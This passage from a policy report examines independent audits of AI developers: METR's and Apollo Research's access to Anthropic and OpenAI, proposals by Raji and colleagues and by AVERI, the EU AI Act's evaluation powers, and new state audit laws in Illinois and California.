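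The agreement is stricter with OpenAI about redactions. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot.

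### Access that the company can withdraw

Critics of the OpenAI programme object first that it gives assessors less access than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts his offer of "employee level" access with a pilot that appears much more restrictive. OpenAI says assessors get some of the internal resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. An employee on the relevant team would not normally have to agree in advance which training run to look at.

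OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz accepts that the pilot may satisfy the Accord but sees the omission as a sign that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger pledge. He hopes he is wrong and that the pilot will lead to broader access. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

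Gyges had made a more basic objection to Anthropic's plan in September, before the company published its terms. He argued that METR was too small for the job and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The comparison with bank supervisors is misleading here, because a bank cannot dismiss the government's supervisors if it dislikes their report. Anthropic gave up its veto over findings in its October terms, which answers part of his complaint. But the terms did not give METR the power to stay against Anthropic's wishes, to demand a particular document or to make Anthropic change anything.

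METR acknowledged in the November assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It criticised them anyway, at least mildly, but readers cannot know whether it would have been more critical if its place at Anthropic had been secure.

The assessment also provided a new example of the close ties Gyges complains about. One member of the team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the same conflict review the person's work. The precaution was sensible, but the episode shows how easily an evaluator's staff could come to see the company they assess as their next employer.

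Access is also not enough to make an evaluation good. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said in October that evaluators need the right expertise, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Hugging Face was then in early talks with Anthropic about doing such work. Her point about comparison applies to the two programmes, because METR measured the speed of research at Anthropic, while OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on the behaviour of its models and the safeguards around them. The four agreements therefore will not show whether OpenAI is accelerating as much as Anthropic.

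The defence of both programmes starts from the fact that the companies were required to do very little. Mowshowitz, despite his criticism, stresses that nobody forced OpenAI to admit anyone and that it chose credible partners for useful investigations. He says much the same of Anthropic's redactions, which he wanted to be lighter but accepts if there would have been no report without them.

The access also produced knowledge that no one outside the company had. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at released models could still argue that Anthropic had made one sudden jump without a lasting change in its rate of progress. The scores of unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. He adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the evidence seems to have changed the minds of people who follow the subject closely.

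The right to disclose redactions may be the most useful term that the evaluators obtained. Readers of HireVue's press release could not tell that the audit covered an atypical case, whereas METR's assessment states at the top that Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. That notice gave the British committee and Piper something specific to ask for. The right offers less protection against a company that refuses to show the evidence at all, because an evaluator can describe the effect of a redaction only if it has seen the redacted material.

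## Proposals and laws that would give auditors powers of their own

METR could read Anthropic's records in late 2026 only because Anthropic let it. Reformers want to give auditors a legal right to some of the access that now requires a company's permission, and to have public bodies make some of the decisions that companies now make. Raji and colleagues proposed an unusually broad plan in 2022. Illinois and California passed laws in 2026 that contain parts of it, but developers in both states still choose and pay their own auditors.

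### A public substitute for each decision

The recommendations match the five decisions that an audited company often controls.

| What the company often decides | Recommended substitute |
|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | A national database of complaints helps regulators pick targets, and an oversight board sets the scope |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | A regulator or accreditation body chooses the auditor, or a common fund pays |
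| What the auditor may see | Vetted auditors get access through a controlled channel |
| What the auditor may publish | Every audit produces a report, which goes into a register |
| What happens afterwards | Auditors return to check, and regulators can use the findings in enforcement |

The database would take reports of harm from anyone. The US Food and Drug Administration runs a similar system for drugs and medical devices, and reinspects products that attract repeated complaints. An AI regulator could likewise offer contracts or bounties to auditors who investigate the systems people complain about most. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections.

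But residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems to city hotlines, so a regulator guided by complaints could miss the people most at risk. Job applicants also can't complain about software they don't know an employer is using. Raji and colleagues therefore want public disclosure of which algorithms are in use, and a regulator that seeks out reports from minorities.

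The proposals would also have auditors answer narrower questions. An auditor who must determine whether an advertising platform is "biased" can define the word to suit the client, but has much less room to do so if the question is whether the platform violates a particular section of the Fair Housing Act.

The oversight board would resemble the one Congress created for financial auditors after Enron collapsed. It could discipline auditors, make them rotate between clients and forbid them to sell those clients other services. Studies of the financial board suggest that its inspections improved audits, partly by driving weaker audit firms out of the market. Auditors it could inspect also did better work than those it could not. The financial board is a better precedent for AI than certification alone, which failed in Gujarat until someone began repeating the auditors' measurements.

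Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to a state licence. Licensing tends to reduce the number of people who can do a job, and studies of accountants and dentists found that stricter licensing did not improve their work. Raji and colleagues would open accreditation to campaign groups, law firms and journalists as well as consultancies and academics.

Some consider lack of access the greatest weakness of AI auditing. Even an auditor who gets inside a company may see only what managers have prepared. One study found that audits by the accountancy firm PwC had missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. An evaluator working inside an AI company faces the same risk if the company decides which employees the evaluator can talk to.

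### Restricted transparency

A register would stop a company from commissioning two audits and showing only the better one. To protect trade secrets, Raji and colleagues propose "restricted transparency". Either the public or only people who apply and pass a check would see a summary, while regulators could see more.

One example comes from the board that oversees financial auditors. When the board inspects an accountancy firm and finds defects in its work, it can publish them only if the firm fails to fix them within 12 months. This gives the firm a strong reason to fix them, and the board knows about them from the start.

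Raji and colleagues do not say whether AI companies should get the same 12 months. Such a rule would speed up some repairs, but it could leave people unaware that a system had harmed them. Suppose a hiring product wrongly rejects 500 disabled applicants a month, and the vendor repairs it nine months after the audit. The vendor would have met the deadline, but the 4,500 people rejected in those nine months would have no evidence to take to court. The register could avoid this by keeping the fault private during the repair and publishing it afterwards.

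Disclosure doesn't always improve behaviour. Some studies found that publishing food inspection results made businesses comply better, but others found no effect. Restaurant grading also led inspectors to inflate grades and spend less time on serious hazards. A register of AI audits would need somebody to check the reports, or companies might compete to get good summaries instead of making safer products.

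### AVERI's levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, and his colleagues apply similar ideas to the most advanced AI. Brundage launched the non-profit institute AVERI alongside their paper in January 2026. The group wants auditors to examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

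Their main contribution is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which would tell readers how much an audit relies on the company's word.

| Level | What the auditor can offer | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, recommended as a minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | A broader view of the company, with more non-public evidence and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
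| 3 | Fewer assumptions still, and wider coverage of systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Continuous checking that can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's two-week test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max looks like level 1, since METR had to assume that OpenAI's assurances were true. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic had some features of level 2. Such a label would be most useful to people who see only an audit's conclusion. If HireVue's press release had been required to state a level, readers would have had at least a hint of how little ORCAA had examined.

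The proposed access would include a model's inner workings, records of its training, staff interviews, and figures on how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic dropped that last subject from METR's assessment partway through. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. Audit reports would follow a fixed structure and expire when their assumptions no longer held, for example after a major change to the model. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

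Under the plan, a developer can still refuse an audit unless a law, an insurer or a customer requires one. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing needs stronger incentives and clear standards. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could win more work if auditing spread. The Decoder reports that AVERI has raised $7.5 million and that its donors include employees of leading AI companies. METR refuses such donations. Brundage describes these donors as insiders who want more accountability. That may be true, but an institute that helps set the terms for auditors would be more credible without their money.

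### The European Commission's own evaluations

Unlike AVERI's plan, the EU's AI Act lets a public body examine a model without the developer's invitation. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a serious risk across the EU, or if the developer's information isn't enough to show that the developer is obeying the law. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

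In such an evaluation, the Commission would choose the questions and the experts, set the level of access, and receive the results directly. But the law does not require it to evaluate every model, or any model on a regular schedule, so how much this power limits developers will depend on how often the Commission uses it.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show how they will comply with the Act, covers routine outside testing. According to Fortune (2026), developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" must give external evaluators free access under the code. But a developer can go without an outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The developer therefore still chooses the evaluator and makes the first judgement about whether it needs one.

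### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, the first two state laws on the safety of frontier AI, do not require independent audits, as the law firm Cooley confirms in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors. When they release a model, they must also disclose how far outsiders helped assess its catastrophic risks. A developer could comply by reporting that no outsider helped. New York's law follows much the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

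Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of developers of the largest AI models when its governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. From 2028, those developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor every year. The Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, and the Act does not limit how many years it can keep the same one.

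The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including the unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The report must describe the auditor's methods, the auditor's conflicts of interest, and any material breaches.

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's section on safety frameworks, but the developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous. A developer could therefore set lax thresholds and still pass the audit, much as platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act can pass audits by standards they helped to set. However, the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made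 in good faith. An auditor in Illinois could compare the public and private versions of a risk report, as METR did at Anthropic, but would not need an invitation to see both.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. It may make the redactions needed to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe and justify each one as far as it safely can. As written, this rule passes the proportionality test.

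The larger problem is that the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. Even if they ask for access to the report, the Act lets the developer redact it. The developer must keep a full copy, which the attorney general could presumably seek in a lawsuit, and the Act exempts any unredacted report that reaches the authorities from freedom of information requests. But no official has an automatic right to check whether the developer redacted too much. Under the restricted transparency that Raji and colleagues describe, regulators would see more than the public.

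Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Those penalties are about 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that makes just over $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

California took the opposite approach in September 2026, regulating auditors without requiring developers to hire them. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme under which the state will designate independent organisations to assess AI. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. After that, nobody may carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company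 needs to comply with state law. An uninvited test like Gender Shades would probably not count, but a broader reading of the definition could force a company's critics to register before testing its products.

| Law | Does it require an outside audit? | Who chooses the auditor? | What do officials receive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No | Not applicable | The developer's own account of outside involvement |
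| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No, but some auditors must register from 2029 | The company | Information about auditors |
| Illinois SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | The developer | The redacted report |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | No, but the Commission can order an evaluation | The Commission | The results |

Virginia has ordered a legislative commission to study licences for AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A bill could follow in 2027. In California, the proposed Assure Act would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's AI rules to more companies (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, December 2026).

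Congress has not passed an audit requirement. In June 2026, the Great American AI Act proposed twice-yearly audits of leading developers and a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes a narrower bill drawn from that act, the FRONTIER Act, which followed in July and proposed audits and transparency reports. The FRONTIER Act had not reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

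### Cost, leaks and a shortage of auditors

Compulsory audits and thorough AI testing can both be expensive. Raji and colleagues cite an estimate that public companies spent an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting rules passed after Enron. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator Jerry McNerney's website.

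These sums are a reason to exempt small companies, as Illinois does. A $2.2 million audit would cost the smallest developer covered by the Illinois law less than 0.5% of its yearly revenue. It is harder to raise the money without making the auditor depend on the client. Illinois already lets its emergency agency charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering the law. The legislature could extend that fee to pay for audits, which would create the common fund that Raji and colleagues recommend.

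Developers also worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under tight controls. Raji and colleagues would let the oversight board revoke the credentials of auditors who sell a client's information or handle it carelessly. But the controls can obstruct an audit. An auditor who is not allowed to take notes will struggle to analyse thousands of records, and the Illinois law does not appoint anyone to decide quickly whether such a restriction is necessary.

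The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve. If every large developer needs an audit in 2028, the few specialist groups could be overwhelmed or lower their standards to keep up. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small specialists form consortia. Training also helps. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food inspectors looking at the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. Large accountancy firms could supply staff quickly, but in their first audits under the Digital Services Act they declined to judge some of the most important duties.

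Companies may also write down less if they expect an auditor to read it. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and suggests that they review how legal privilege applies. From the public's point of view, the law is meant to produce reports that help regulators. But because a careful lawyer could keep documents uninformative, auditors would also have to interview staff.

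### When the regulator is too close to the industry

Giving these decisions to a public body helps only if that body is independent. The people best qualified to sit on an AI oversight board would often have worked for AI developers or the groups that evaluate them, and might hope to do so again. Waiting periods and disclosure of financial interests would reduce the risk, though strict rules would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

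A board could also fail without being captured. Raji and colleagues note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face recognition for years but did not measure how error rates differed between demographic groups until after the Gender Shades study. New York City's regulator missed problems in hiring audits that the State Comptroller's staff found in the same documents. In both cases another body was free to check and publish. A public register and legal protection for uninvited auditors are therefore the best safeguards against a weak regulator.

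### Whether audits displace stronger limits

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, doubts that better audits are the right goal. In its view, audits usually test whether a system performs as it should, not whether a company should be allowed to build or sell it. A face recognition product that worked equally well for everyone would pass a bias audit but could still help police follow people at a protest.

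It also argues that audits suit large companies. They can absorb procedures and paperwork more easily than a ban, and several have published their own audit tools, which helps them shape what counts as a good audit. Researchers and communities with far less money have to do the work of finding harm. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called this "a fairly weak foundation" for regulating companies worth billions of dollars.

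Later events offer some evidence for this view. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI also supported California's two laws and a federal audit requirement. A company may want rules that bind its competitors too, so this support doesn't prove that the laws are weak. The Great American AI Act is better evidence, because it offered audits in exchange for a freeze on state laws that might have set stricter limits.

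Supporters of audits can reply that most limits need someone to check them. If a law bans a system that rejects too many disabled applicants, or forbids a developer to train a model beyond a certain level of danger, an inspector still has to find out what the company did. Audits can also help build the case for a ban, as when campaigners used Gender Shades to call for a halt to police use of facial recognition. Brundage and colleagues present auditing as an addition to regulation and stress that auditors need meaningful standards to apply.

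The AI Now Institute partly agrees with these proposals. It calls access to platform data necessary and supports legal protection for good-faith researchers. It also contrasts broad audits with investigations in which regulators check whether a company broke a clearly defined rule. One example is the Australian competition regulator's examination of the travel site Trivago's algorithm. Such investigations resemble the audits Raji and colleagues want, which are tied to a particular law.

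The objection is therefore stronger against the laws legislators have passed than against audits in general. New York City sets no passing score for its impact ratios, and Illinois lets developers write their own thresholds. To answer the objection, each law would need a limit that the company did not set and a penalty large enough to make the company comply.
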